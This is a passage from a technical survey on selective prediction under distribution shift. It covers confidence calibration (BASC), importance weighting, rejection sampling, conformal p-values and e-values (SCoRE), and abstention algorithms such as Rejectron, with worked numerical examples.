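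The method comes with a guarantee about self-consistency, not correctness. As the number n of questions in the second stage grows, the average gap between BASC's confidence and the true rate of agreement shrinks at least as fast as √(log n) / n^(1/6), up to a constant, if later questions come from the same distribution. Writing C for BASC's confidence and Z for correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), Zollo and colleagues split the error that matters into two parts:

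|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

More unlabeled questions reduce only the first part. The second part is large when a model confidently repeats a wrong answer. For example, a model with outdated knowledge could name the same former record holder in every sample.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. They used 400 unlabeled questions and 800 responses for each. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 19.7 points when confidence came from the probabilities of the generated words and 8.3 with BASC. It was 5.1 when the same two-stage method used true labels.

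Zollo and colleagues also measured selective accuracy at abstention rates from 5% to 90%. Across this range, accuracy on the remaining answers was higher with BASC than with word probabilities or the model's stated confidence. With stated confidence, accuracy improved little once the system abstained on more than about half the questions. BASC's average confidence was also much closer to the true accuracy, among both accepted and rejected answers. This experiment comes closer to testing threshold choice than anything above, but they fixed the abstention rate instead of choosing τ to meet an error limit. The unlabeled questions also came from the same dataset as the test questions.

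BASC's ranking is still modest. A right answer outscored a wrong one 68.5% of the time when the score was trained on two responses per question and 70.8% when it was trained on five, compared with 65.5% for word probabilities. Sampling 100 responses to every test question raised this to 83.6%, so a developer who can sample repeatedly after deployment has a much better score available.

To test BASC under shift, Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one group of languages or one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. They measured calibration error, not selective accuracy. The table also includes a version of BASC that skips the learned score and recalibrates the word probabilities directly.

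| Shift | Word probabilities | Recalibrated word probabilities | BASC with learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Between mathematics datasets | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

A developer with unlabeled target questions can reduce calibration error by refitting BASC on them. The tests without shift are effectively this case, and their calibration error was 4.6 points on mathematics and 11.9 on question answering, compared with 9.5 and 15.7 after a transfer.

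Even 11.9 points is a lot for setting a threshold. If the system accepts answers with C ≥ τ, its predicted selective error is one minus their average confidence, and the prediction can be wrong by as much as

calibration error / coverage

At 50% coverage, an average gap of 11.9 points means the true selective error can be up to 23.8 points above the prediction. The difference will often be smaller, because overconfidence at some scores offsets underconfidence at others. But a developer with a 10% error limit would need target labels to find out whether it is small enough.

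## Error guarantees from reweighted source labels

The estimates in the previous section give no error guarantee for the threshold chosen from them. Under covariate shift, a developer can get a guarantee from existing source labels by giving more weight to the kinds of input that are more common in the target domain, but the right weights are hard to find.

### Weighted selective error

The weight of a source example is its density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out why these weights work. For any quantity h(x, y), its weighted average over the source domain is

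Σ p(x) p(y|x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × h(x, y) = Σ q(x) p(y|x) h(x, y)

If p(y|x) is the same in both domains, the right side is the plain average of h over the target domain. Let h be 1 for accepted wrong answers and 0 otherwise, and the average is the share of target inputs that the system answers wrongly. Let h be 1 for all accepted answers, and it is coverage. Dividing one by the other gives the formula for selective error stated earlier. On a labeled source sample, it becomes

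weighted selective error = total weight of accepted wrong source examples / total weight of accepted source examples

Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

In the running example, the high, medium and low bands hold 500, 300 and 200 source questions, and 300, 400 and 300 target questions. Their weights are therefore 0.6, 1.33 and 1.5. At the old threshold, the system accepts the upper two bands, with 20 source errors in the high band and 60 in the medium band:

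(20 × 0.6 + 60 × 1.33) / (500 × 0.6 + 300 × 1.33) = 92/700 = 13.1%

The estimated accuracy is 86.9%, which is correct for World A. Any estimate based on confidence alone is the same for both worlds, so this one is wrong for World B.

Weights based on the type of question solve this in the version of World B where every question is multi-step. Short source questions then get weight 0. The 100 multi-step questions in the high band get weight 3, and the 150 in the medium band get weight 2.67. With 15 and 45 errors among them, the weighted selective error is

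(15 × 3 + 45 × 2.67) / (100 × 3 + 150 × 2.67) = 165/700 = 23.6%

This is the correct figure for World B. Covariate shift justifies weights that depend on the full input, and confidence is only one feature of that input.

In *Stratified Learning*, Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) use e(x), the probability that an input x came from the source domain rather than the target domain. They prove that, under covariate shift, source and target inputs with the same e(x) have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. Grouping source examples by e(x) is therefore valid, but grouping them by confidence may not be.

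### Estimating the weights

A developer rarely knows w(x), but can estimate it with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Pool source inputs with unlabeled target inputs, and tag each input with its domain.
2. Train a classifier to predict the tag, so that it outputs an estimate of e(x).
3. Set w(x) = (n_S/n_T) × (1 − e(x))/e(x), where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs in the pool.
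4. Apply the weights to labeled source examples that neither this classifier nor the deployed model trained on.

Kimura and Hino also describe methods that estimate the ratio directly, for example by weighting the source inputs so that their mean matches the target inputs' mean. Matching a few averages does not guarantee the right ratio, and the estimates get much worse when the domains are far apart.

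Weighting also requires the overlap between domains described earlier. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a college that knows graduation outcomes only for the students it admitted. If admission depended only on recorded features, the shift from past students to new applicants is a covariate shift. But if the college never admitted anyone with low grades, reweighting past students can't show how applicants with low grades would do.

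Even with overlap, some weights can be extreme, and these are the hardest to estimate. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, lowering e(x) from 1% to 0.5% raises the weight from 99 to 199, while raising e(x) from 50% to 50.5% only lowers the weight from 1 to 0.98.

Text probably makes this worse because it has so many features, and Autenrieth and colleagues note that the variance of weighted estimates can rise sharply with the number of features. A classifier may be able to tell Reddit posts from Wikipedia passages by style alone. Almost every Wikipedia passage then gets a weight near zero, and a few unusual ones carry most of the total weight. If style has little effect on whether the model answers correctly, weighting by it wastes labels without correcting any error. The developer could give the classifier fewer features, but then the chance of a correct answer given those features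 alone has to be the same in both domains, and World B shows how that can fail.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much data the weights leave:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A weighted average of n examples is about as precise as a plain average of n_eff examples, if the individual outcomes are equally variable. Suppose 900 source examples have weight 0.1 and 100 have weight 9.1. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares to 9 + 8,281 = 8,290, so

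n_eff = 1,000,000 / 8,290 ≈ 121

The 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 121, not much more than the number of heavily weighted labels, which is 100. For selective error, the sums should include only the accepted examples. In World B, weighting by question type reduces the 800 accepted source questions to an effective sample size of 249.

One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which Kimura and Hino describe as more robust but biased. In this example, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 121 to 344 but cuts the heavy group's share of the total weight from 91% to 51%. If the system answers every input and gets 20% of the heavy group and 5% of the light group wrong, the estimated error drops from the correct 18.7% to 12.7%. A developer with a 15% error limit would then deploy a system whose true error exceeds that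 limit.

A sample can have a high effective sample size (n_eff) and still miss part of the target domain. Suppose one kind of question makes up 1% of the source domain and 30% of the target domain. A sample of 50 source questions has a 61% chance of containing none of this kind. When that happens, the sampled questions all have the same weight, so n_eff is 50, the maximum, even though the estimate leaves out 30% of the target domain.

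*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) shows the same effect in a simulation. The source and target inputs followed normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.75 for the source and 1 for the target. The weighted estimate of the loss was right on average, but most small samples gave estimates that were too low, and a few gave estimates that were far too high. With samples of two examples, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it. The imbalance faded as the samples grew, though Kouw and Loog expect inputs with more dimensions to need more data. When the source domain is broader than the target domain, the skew reverses and most samples overestimate the loss. Developers therefore have the most reason to distrust a low loss estimate when they move a system from a narrow domain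 to a broad one.

### Rejection sampling

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, turn the weights into a guarantee by throwing away source examples until the rest look like a target sample. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to a high-probability guarantee.) If b is at least as large as the largest weight, the steps are:

1. For each labeled source example, draw a random number V between 0 and 1.
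2. Keep the example if V ≤ w(x)/b.
3. Treat the kept examples as a random labeled sample from the target domain.

If the weights are correct and covariate shift holds, the kept examples follow the target distribution, and an ordinary binomial bound applies to them. In World A, b is 1.5, so the procedure keeps about 200 high, 267 medium and 200 low questions, which matches the target mix of 3:4:3.

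Park and colleagues construct prediction sets, but a developer can use the same sample to test a threshold τ by applying the binomial bound to the answers that the system accepts. A developer who tries several thresholds needs to correct for multiple tests, because selective error can go up or down as τ changes. Park and colleagues can search for the best cut-off without this correction, because adding labels to a prediction set can only make it more likely to contain the correct one.

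On average, the procedure keeps m/b of m source examples, or about 110 of 1,000 with the weights of 0.1 and 9.1 above. A certificate that would take 60 random target labels therefore takes about 550 source labels.

#### Allowing for errors in the weights

The kept examples follow the target distribution only if the weights are exact. Park and colleagues therefore compute an interval for each weight. They sort inputs into ten bins by the output of a source-versus-target classifier, count the source and target inputs in each bin, and use binomial bounds on the bin's share of each domain's inputs. They also assume that the densities vary little within a bin, up to a limit the user must specify.

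The guarantee uses the worst case, in which each source example that counts as an error gets the highest weight in its interval and each correct one gets the lowest. If the intervals contain all the true weights with probability 1 − δ_w, and the binomial bound holds with probability 1 − δ_C, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ_C − δ_w. The same worst case works for selective error at a fixed τ, because accepting another error can only raise the bound and accepting another correct answer can only lower it.

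Park and colleagues tested this on images, allowing at most 10% of prediction sets to miss the correct label. For sketches and infographics, the source data were 50,000 labeled images in six styles, with 345 classes. For the altered photographs, the source data were 20,000 ordinary photographs with 1,000 classes. Each table cell gives the share of sets that missed the correct label, then the average number of labels per set.

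| Target images | No weights | Classifier weights | Binned weights | Binned weights with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 labels | 9.7%, 28.2 labels | 10.5%, 26.1 labels | 7.8%, 40.3 labels |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 labels | 8.5%, 202.6 labels | 10.7%, 177.4 labels | 7.8%, 216.4 labels |
| Altered photographs | 12.7%, 9.3 labels | 0.0%, 1,000 labels | 9.5%, 15.9 labels | 6.1%, 35.8 labels |

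Weighting removed most of the excess error, but with binned weights and no intervals, the error still slightly exceeded the limit on sketches and infographics. Adding the intervals brought the error within the limit but made the prediction sets larger, partly because Park and colleagues allowed a failure probability of only 1 in 100,000.

On the altered photographs, the method listed every label when it used unbinned classifier weights. Park and colleagues attribute this to badly calibrated weights. A few huge weight estimates would be enough to cause it, because they raise b and leave almost no examples in the sample. A selective predictor would then abstain on every input.

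These results do not translate directly into coverage, but weighting can do little for a weak model. For example, the classifier got 71.3% of the infographics wrong, so even with a perfect ranking it could answer at most 32% of them at a 10% error limit.

The altered photographs also had no exact counterparts among the originals. Park and colleagues first trained the network to represent both kinds of photograph in similar ways, then computed weights from that representation. This creates overlap, but the guarantee now requires that images with the same representation have the same label probabilities in both domains, which training the representations to match does not ensure.

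Two later papers extend the method. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a version that corrects for the estimated weights instead of assuming the worst case and uses an approximate bound suited to large samples. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) uses the worst-case approach for label shift, where the weights are easier to estimate because there is only one per class.

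### Weighted p-values

Rejection sampling discards most of the labels when the weights are uneven. Jin and Candès keep all the source examples and use them to select cases from the target domain that are likely to have a large outcome, such as drug candidates that bind strongly to a given molecule. Selecting answers that are likely to be right is the same problem, where the outcome is whether the answer is correct.

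A p-value measures how surprising an observation would be if some hypothesis were true. Here the hypothesis is that an answer is wrong, and the surprise is that the system is so confident in it. For a target input x, a simple form of Jin and Candès's p-value is

p = [w(x) + total weight of wrong source answers with a score of at least g(x)] / [w(x) + total weight of all source examples]

If the weights are correct, the chance that an answer is wrong and also has p ≤ t is at most t.

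The formula includes the input's own weight because the source data provide little evidence about inputs that are rare there. Suppose there are 100 source examples with a total weight of 100, and none of the wrong answers among them scores as high as the new input's answer. An input with weight 1 then gets a p-value of 1%, and an input with weight 9.1 gets 8.3%.

Accepting every answer with p ≤ 10% limits wrong answers to 10% of all questions, but selective error, the error rate among accepted answers, can still be higher. In World A, the p-value is 1.3% for answers in the high band, 9.3% in the medium band and 24.3% in the low band, so the rule accepts the upper two bands. The system then gives wrong answers to 9.2% of all questions, but its selective error is 13.1%.

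To limit errors among accepted answers, one can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a batch rule like that of Huang and colleagues. For m target inputs, it finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most αj/m, then accepts the answers with the j smallest p-values. For a batch of 1,000 questions in World A, it accepts all 300 in the high band. If it breaks ties at random, as Jin and Candès's full formula does, it also accepts about 175 from the medium band. The total of about 475 is very close to the 480 answers that the best possible threshold allows.

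The usual proof that this procedure works does not apply. It assumes that the p-values, which all depend on the same source examples, are related in a particular way, so that they tend to rise and fall together. Jin and Candès show that unequal weights can break this pattern. It is unclear whether the procedure still meets its limit in small samples.

Weighted conformalized selection solves this by computing a separate cut-off for each target input. For each input j, it calculates a new set of p-values for the whole batch. The p-value for j in this set is independent of the others, given the unordered pool of source examples and input j. The proof uses this independence in place of the missing pattern. If the weights are exact, the method limits the expected share of errors among the accepted answers in a batch, at any sample size and for any model.

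### E-values and SCoRE

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, avoid the dependence problem by using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. For example, if the hypothesis is true, an e-value of 20 or more can occur at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

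Their framework, SCoRE, changes the definition to cover losses of any size between 0 and 1. Let L be the unknown loss from trusting an output, which for a simple answer is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A risk-adjusted e-value E is never negative and satisfies

average of L × E ≤ 1

Accepting an output when E ≥ 1/α keeps the average loss at or below α, with rejected outputs counted as zero loss. Whenever the rule accepts an output, αE is at least 1, so the loss L is at most αLE, and the average of αLE is at most α. Like the simple p-value rule, this limits the errors among all inputs.

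For errors among accepted answers, SCoRE works on a batch of m target inputs:

1. For each candidate cut-off, add up the weights of the accepted wrong source answers and of the new input, and divide by the total weight of the source examples and the new input. Divide the result by the share of the batch that passes the cut-off. This estimates selective error.
2. Take the most permissive cut-off at which the estimate is at most α.
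3. If the new input does not pass, set its e-value to 0. Otherwise set

   E = (total source weight + w(x)) / (weight of accepted wrong source answers + w(x))

4. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest, and accept the first k, for the largest k at which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk).

The formulas here assume each answer is either right or wrong. For other losses, SCoRE multiplies each source weight by the observed loss and takes the smallest e-value over all possible losses for the new input.

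In World A, the estimate is about 4.2% for the high band alone and 13.3% with the medium band included, so only the high band meets the cut-off. Each of its 300 answers gets an e-value of 1,000.6/12.6, or about 79, and all other answers get 0. Accepting 300 answers requires e-values of at least 1,000/(0.1 × 300), or about 33, so all 300 are accepted. With a finer-grained score, part of the medium band would also be accepted.

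The limit on the expected error in step 4 holds however the e-values depend on each other, so unequal weights do not invalidate it. But the method can be too conservative, so Bai and Jin also divide the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1 before step 4. This never reduces the number of accepted answers, and it preserves the guarantee. In their simulations with covariate shift, it substantially increased the number of accepted cases. However, because the number is random, two runs on the same batch may accept different answers.

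When answers are simply right or wrong and there is no shift, a slightly modified SCoRE makes exactly the same selections as an earlier p-value method. E-values therefore offer an advantage mainly when losses come in degrees, such as the number of mistaken findings in a medical report.

### The cost of a large weight

Aldirawi and colleagues extend their analysis of threshold searches to weighted source labels. Recall that without weights, the average loss can exceed its limit by up to 5.6 percentage points with 100 candidate thresholds and 1,000 labels. If no weight is larger than W, the main term of the excess becomes

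W × √[log(2m)/(2n)] + W / (2√[2n log(2m)])

where m is the number of candidates, n is the number of source labels and the loss is at most 1. With W = 9.1, the 5.6 points become 51, which makes the bound useless for a 10% limit. Even 100,000 labels leave an excess of about 5 points, and the excess in selective error can be larger still.

The bound grows in proportion to W, so keeping the excess the same takes W² times as many labels, or 83 times as many for W = 9.1. The effective sample size in the earlier example suggests that the real loss of precision is equivalent to needing only about 8 times as many. The bound is looser because it depends only on the largest weight, regardless of how few examples have it. Aldirawi and colleagues mention cutting off large weights, which makes the estimate less variable but generally biases it.

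The result concerns an average over calibration samples, and the paper reports no experiment with a shift. A developer certifying one threshold would do better with rejection sampling, which also depends on the largest weight but needs only 9.1 times as many labels.

### Guarantees with estimated weights

With exact weights and covariate shift, all four methods have guarantees for finite samples. With estimated weights, much less remains:

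| Method | What it limits | Guarantee with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with a binomial test | Selective error of the chosen threshold, with high probability | Holds at any sample size if the intervals for the weights are valid |
| Weighted conformalized selection | Expected share of errors among accepted answers in a batch | Holds in the limit of large samples if either the weights or the score converge to the ideal ones |
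| SCoRE | Average loss among accepted answers in a batch, or average accepted loss over all inputs | Holds in the limit of large samples if the weights converge to the true ones |
| Aldirawi and colleagues' weighted rule | Average accepted loss over all inputs, up to the excess above | None for the chosen threshold |

For a fixed threshold, Aldirawi and colleagues show that errors in the weights can shift the expected loss by as much as the average size of those errors. If the estimated weights are off by 0.05 on average, the loss can be 5 percentage points higher than it seems, no matter how many labels the developer has.

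To guard against bad weights in SCoRE, Bai and Jin adjust them so that the weighted source data satisfy a balance condition based on a model of the expected loss. In large samples, the limit then holds if either the weights or the loss model is correct. A developer with poor weights may still have a good loss model, but cannot confirm this without target labels.

Bai and Jin also tested SCoRE with estimated weights. In one experiment, they selected drug candidates from 906 compounds and defined the loss as the difficulty of making a compound that turned out to be inactive. They created a shift by drawing test compounds with a probability that depended on molecular weight, then trained a classifier to estimate the weights that correct for this shift. Over 100 runs, the average loss stayed within the limit at the levels they tried. It also stayed within the limit in simulations with 1,000 labeled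 examples and three kinds of shift.

This is encouraging, but the shifts were mild. In the drug experiment, the weighting formula keeps the weights within a factor of two of each other, so the effective sample size cannot fall below 89% of the actual one. In one of the simulations, the weights differ by up to a factor of about six, compared with a factor of 91 in the example with weights of 0.1 and 9.1.

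Evidence from language models is limited. Bai and Jin used SCoRE to select chest X-ray reports written by a model that takes images as input. The loss compared 14 possible findings in each report with those in a human expert's report. With only 100 labeled reports for calibration, the average loss stayed within its limits. But the calibration and test reports came from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test the weights. In the earlier experiment that moved from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge, reweighting recovered some coverage for Llama, but much less than 100 labels from ARC did.

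A developer can also use a few target labels to check the weighting. Autenrieth and colleagues point out that, under covariate shift, source and target inputs with the same e(x) should have the same outcomes on average. Suppose that, among questions with the same e(x), the system gets 10% of the source questions wrong but 12 of 40 randomly chosen target questions wrong. Chance alone would almost never produce so many errors, so either the classifier has grouped unlike questions together or the correct answers have changed. In both cases, the developer should not rely on a threshold certified with those weights.

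## Abstaining on inputs unlike the source data

Weighting by the density ratio fails for inputs that never occur in the source domain. For example, lung scans from before 2019 include no cases of COVID-19, so a model trained on them may miss the signs of the disease. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this example to motivate a method that takes labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs and learns where to abstain. They call the problem PQ learning, after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q, and their method assumes nothing about how the input distributions P and Q are related.

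### What PQ learning promises

The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. The set S replaces the confidence score and its threshold. For a chosen tolerance ε, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(a source input is outside S) + P(a target input is in S and h gets it wrong) ≤ ε

The first term stops the learner from abstaining on everything. The second is the fraction of all target inputs that the learner answers incorrectly. Dividing this fraction by coverage gives the selective error.

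PQ learning still assumes that one labeling rule is correct in both domains and that this rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Without a limit on complexity, the learner could infer nothing about new inputs from the source labels. Complexity is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of rules that label a number positive when it reaches some cut-off has d = 1.

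### Searching for rivals

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h that gets every source example right.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on every source example but contradicts it on as many of the still-accepted target inputs as possible.
3. If the rival contradicts h on more than a share ε of the target inputs, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2.
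4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h wherever all the rivals found so far agree with it.

The search in step 2 is ordinary training on an artificial dataset. Each of the n source examples appears n + 1 times with its true label, and each accepted target input appears once with the opposite of h's answer. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival. It has to fit every source example, because one mistake there adds n + 1 errors, more than it could avoid on all n target inputs.

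The true labeling rule also fits the source labels, so it is a possible rival. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, the search would find the true rule, or a rival that disagrees with h even more often, and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so the algorithm runs for at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron uses disagreement to decide where to abstain, and Rosenfeld and Garg's critic uses it similarly to estimate accuracy.

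Suppose inputs are numbers, and the correct label is positive at or above some unknown cut-off and negative below it. Source inputs fill two ranges: 0 to 4, where every label is negative, and 6 to 10, where every label is positive. Any cut-off between 4 and 6 fits them, and h uses 5. Of 1,000 target inputs, 500 are distributed like the source inputs, 400 lie evenly between 4 and 6, and 100 lie near 20.

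With ε at 5%, a rival with a cut-off just above 4 disagrees with h on the 200 inputs between 4 and 5, and a second rival with a cut-off at 6 disagrees with h on the 200 between 5 and 6. Rejectron abstains on both groups and then stops. It still answers the inputs near 20, because every cut-off that fits the source data classifies them as positive. If only 30 target inputs had been in the gap, no rival could have disagreed with h on more than about 15 of them, and Rejectron would have answered every input.

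### Comparison with distance rules

A common alternative is to abstain on inputs far from the source data. The table compares this distance rule with Rejectron when the true cut-off is 4.1. The distance rule abstains when the nearest source input is more than 0.5 away.

| Rule | Target inputs answered | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Distance rule | 700 | 80 | 11.4% |
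| Rejectron | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejectron without source labels | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The distance rule rejects the inputs near 20, which h gets right, and accepts inputs just inside the gap, some of which h gets wrong. A stricter distance limit would remove those errors but would still reject the inputs near 20.

The last row shows a variant of Rejectron that searches for pairs of classifiers that agree on the source inputs, regardless of those inputs' labels. Classifiers with cut-offs at 11 and 25 both label every source input negative but disagree at 20, so this variant also abstains there. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject inputs unnecessarily. Its advantage is that it works with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes.

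Rejectron answers near 20 only because it assumes a single cut-off. If the numbers were results of a blood test where both low and high values are negative, all 100 answers near 20 could be wrong. The distance rule would have avoided those errors.

Distance also does not reveal errors when many target inputs cluster around one mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and used two target sets, each half ordinary lowercase letters. The rest of the first set was capitals, and the rest of the second was thousands of almost identical copies of eight images that a classifier had got wrong. They trained a second classifier to tell source from target images and abstained on the images that looked most like target images. With a suitable threshold, this method abstained on few source images and had a low selective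 error on target images.

SelectiveNet, an earlier network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that learns from source data alone when to abstain, answered 54% of the set with capitals and got only 0.8% of those wrong. On the set with copied mistakes, its reported error was 77%, though this figure probably covers only the copies, since half of that set was ordinary letters. Unlabeled target inputs were therefore needed to handle the deliberate attack but not the natural change. The experiment used a simplified method with no search for rivals, so it is weak evidence of how well the full algorithm works.

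### How many examples the guarantee takes

With n labeled source examples and n unlabeled target inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε\* of source inputs and answers at most 2ε\* of target inputs wrongly, where

ε\* = √[8d ln(2n)/n] + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For the cut-off rule and δ = 5%, 10,000 examples of each kind give ε\* = 9.4%, so the bound on target error is 18.7%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 170,000 examples of each kind. The constants may be loose, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can achieve a better rate than order √(d/n), even with unlimited target inputs. When the domains are the same, a rate of order d/n is achievable, up to logarithmic factors.

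This guarantee is not very useful for large neural networks. A network that can learn arbitrary labels can agree with h on the source sample and disagree with it on almost every other input, so Rejectron would abstain nearly everywhere, even on new source inputs. Allowing only simple rival classifiers prevents this, but they may not include the true labeling rule.

### A price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, remove the limit on source abstentions. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) An error costs 1, an abstention costs a smaller amount κ, and the aim is a low average cost on the target inputs. Their method first fits h. It then chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining on each target input xᵢ so as to minimize

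the largest value, over all classifiers g that fit the source labels, of (1/n) Σ [κaᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × 1{g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)}]

This is the highest loss consistent with the source labels. Every quantity in it is known, so the method can minimize it without target labels.

In the cut-off example with κ = 0.1, answering everything could give a loss of about 0.2 per input, while abstaining on the 400 inputs in the gap gives a loss of 0.04, so the method abstains on them. If the gap contained 30 inputs instead, Rejectron would answer them, but this method would still abstain, because abstaining gives a loss of 0.003 and answering could give 0.015.

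The method still answers on some inputs whose labels are uncertain. Suppose at most one possible input is positive and all the source examples are negative. Any new target input could be the positive one. If there are 300 different new inputs, calling them all negative risks only one error, while abstaining on them all counts as 30 errors, so the method answers. If the 300 are copies of one new input, answering risks 300 errors, so it abstains.

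Kalai and Kanade prove that

expected cost ≤ κ × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

The total variation distance is the smallest share of target inputs one must replace to match the source distribution. It is 50% in the cut-off example, so with κ = 0.1 and n = 1,000 the bound is 7.3%. With the same number of examples, the PQ bound on target error is 59%. The method with an abstention penalty does better because it can abstain freely on inputs that are rare in the source domain but common in the target domain, whereas a PQ learner must limit how often it abstains on them.

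Total variation distance can overstate the problem. If source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and target inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 50% even though every target input lies within the source range. A tighter version of the bound multiplies κ by only the target probability in excess of k times the source probability, and multiplies the second term by k. In this example, the excess is zero when k = 2.

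The guarantee holds on average over samples, not with high probability for each sample, and it does not limit selective error. An average loss of 5% at κ = 0.1 could mean abstaining on half the inputs with no errors, or answering everything with 5% errors. A developer with a fixed error limit would have to choose κ without knowing the resulting error rate.

### Low coverage, noisy labels and changed answers

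PQ learning limits abstentions on source inputs, but a deployer cares about coverage on the target domain. The two are linked by

target abstention ≤ source abstention + total variation distance

If the domains don't overlap, the distance is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. If all 1,000 target inputs had been in the gap between 4 and 6, Rejectron could have abstained on every one and still satisfied its guarantee. Abstention on familiar inputs is more limited. If a system abstains on 2% of source inputs, then abstentions on inputs that are at most three times as frequent in the target domain as in the source domain make up at most 6% of all target inputs. The developer can also detect low coverage before deployment by measuring it on unlabeled target inputs.

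Errors in the source labels are harder to handle. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs in both domains, no method can guarantee that target error and source abstention are both below √(η/8). This bound is 5% for η = 2% and 10% for η = 8%. Randomly flipped labels do less damage, as long as fewer than half are wrong for any kind of input, because additional source examples can compensate.

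Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the best known error guarantee for an efficient algorithm. With source abstention limited to ρ, it is

target error ≤ λ_T + (λ_S + lowest possible source error)/ρ + ε

λ_S and λ_T are the source and target errors of the classifier with the lowest total error over the two domains. If λ_S and the lowest source error are both 1% and ρ is 5%, the middle term alone is 40%. The question-answering system in the running example gets 18% of source questions wrong. If no classifier in its class could do better, the bound would be above 100% unless the system abstained on more than 36% of source questions.

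A change in the labeling rule adds to λ_T. Rejectron does not protect against such a change, because the rival classifiers must agree with h on every source example. If the source data contains an old basketball question whose answer has since changed, the algorithm will keep giving the old answer.

### Computing the rivals

Finding the best rival requires minimizing errors on labels that perhaps no classifier can fit perfectly, which is computationally intractable in the worst case even for very simple classes. A developer can train an ordinary network to search for a rival instead, but the guarantee no longer holds if training misses a good one.

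The easier method of training a classifier to recognize target inputs, then abstaining on those it picks out, can fail. Kalai and Kanade (2021) give an example in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. Suppose the class contains only straight lines through the origin, the source inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the target adds v and −v. The source labels don't determine the labels of the new points, so the system should abstain on them. But any line through the origin that has v on one side also has either u or −u on that side, so no line can separate the new pair from the old one.

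Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first splits the inputs by h's answer, which leaves one old and one new point in each part, so a line can separate them. In each part, the algorithm repeatedly looks for a classifier that flags target inputs but almost no source inputs. This is an easier learning problem than Rejectron's, but still hard in general. They show that solving it for simple "and" rules, such as "fever and cough", would solve a long-open problem about learning rules that join several "and" rules with "or".

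Efficient algorithms exist when the source inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent fair coin flips. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first such algorithms for PQ learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' algorithm fits a classifier, then repeatedly searches for a polynomial that takes much larger values on target inputs than on source inputs with the same predicted answer, and abstains where that polynomial is large. For "or" combinations of total size s over N coin flips, this reduces the running time from roughly N^√s to N^(log² s). Real text and images do not have such distributions, so these results are far from practical use.

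### Rejecting a whole target sample

In *testable distribution shift* (TDS) learning, the learner either rejects the entire target sample or returns a classifier that answers every input and has error at most ε. It must accept, with high probability, when the source and target distributions are identical. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a test that fits a classifier and finds the region where some classifier that nearly matches it on the source domain disagrees with it. The test rejects the sample if more than a fraction ε/2 of target inputs fall in that region.

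In the cut-off example, 40% of target inputs are in the gap, so coverage is zero, compared with 60% for Rejectron. Even 30 inputs in the gap would lead to rejection at ε = 5%, because they exceed the 2.5% allowed. A stricter definition, tolerant TDS learning, also requires the learner to accept when the two distributions are close but not identical. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' method meets this definition for the same convenient source distributions.

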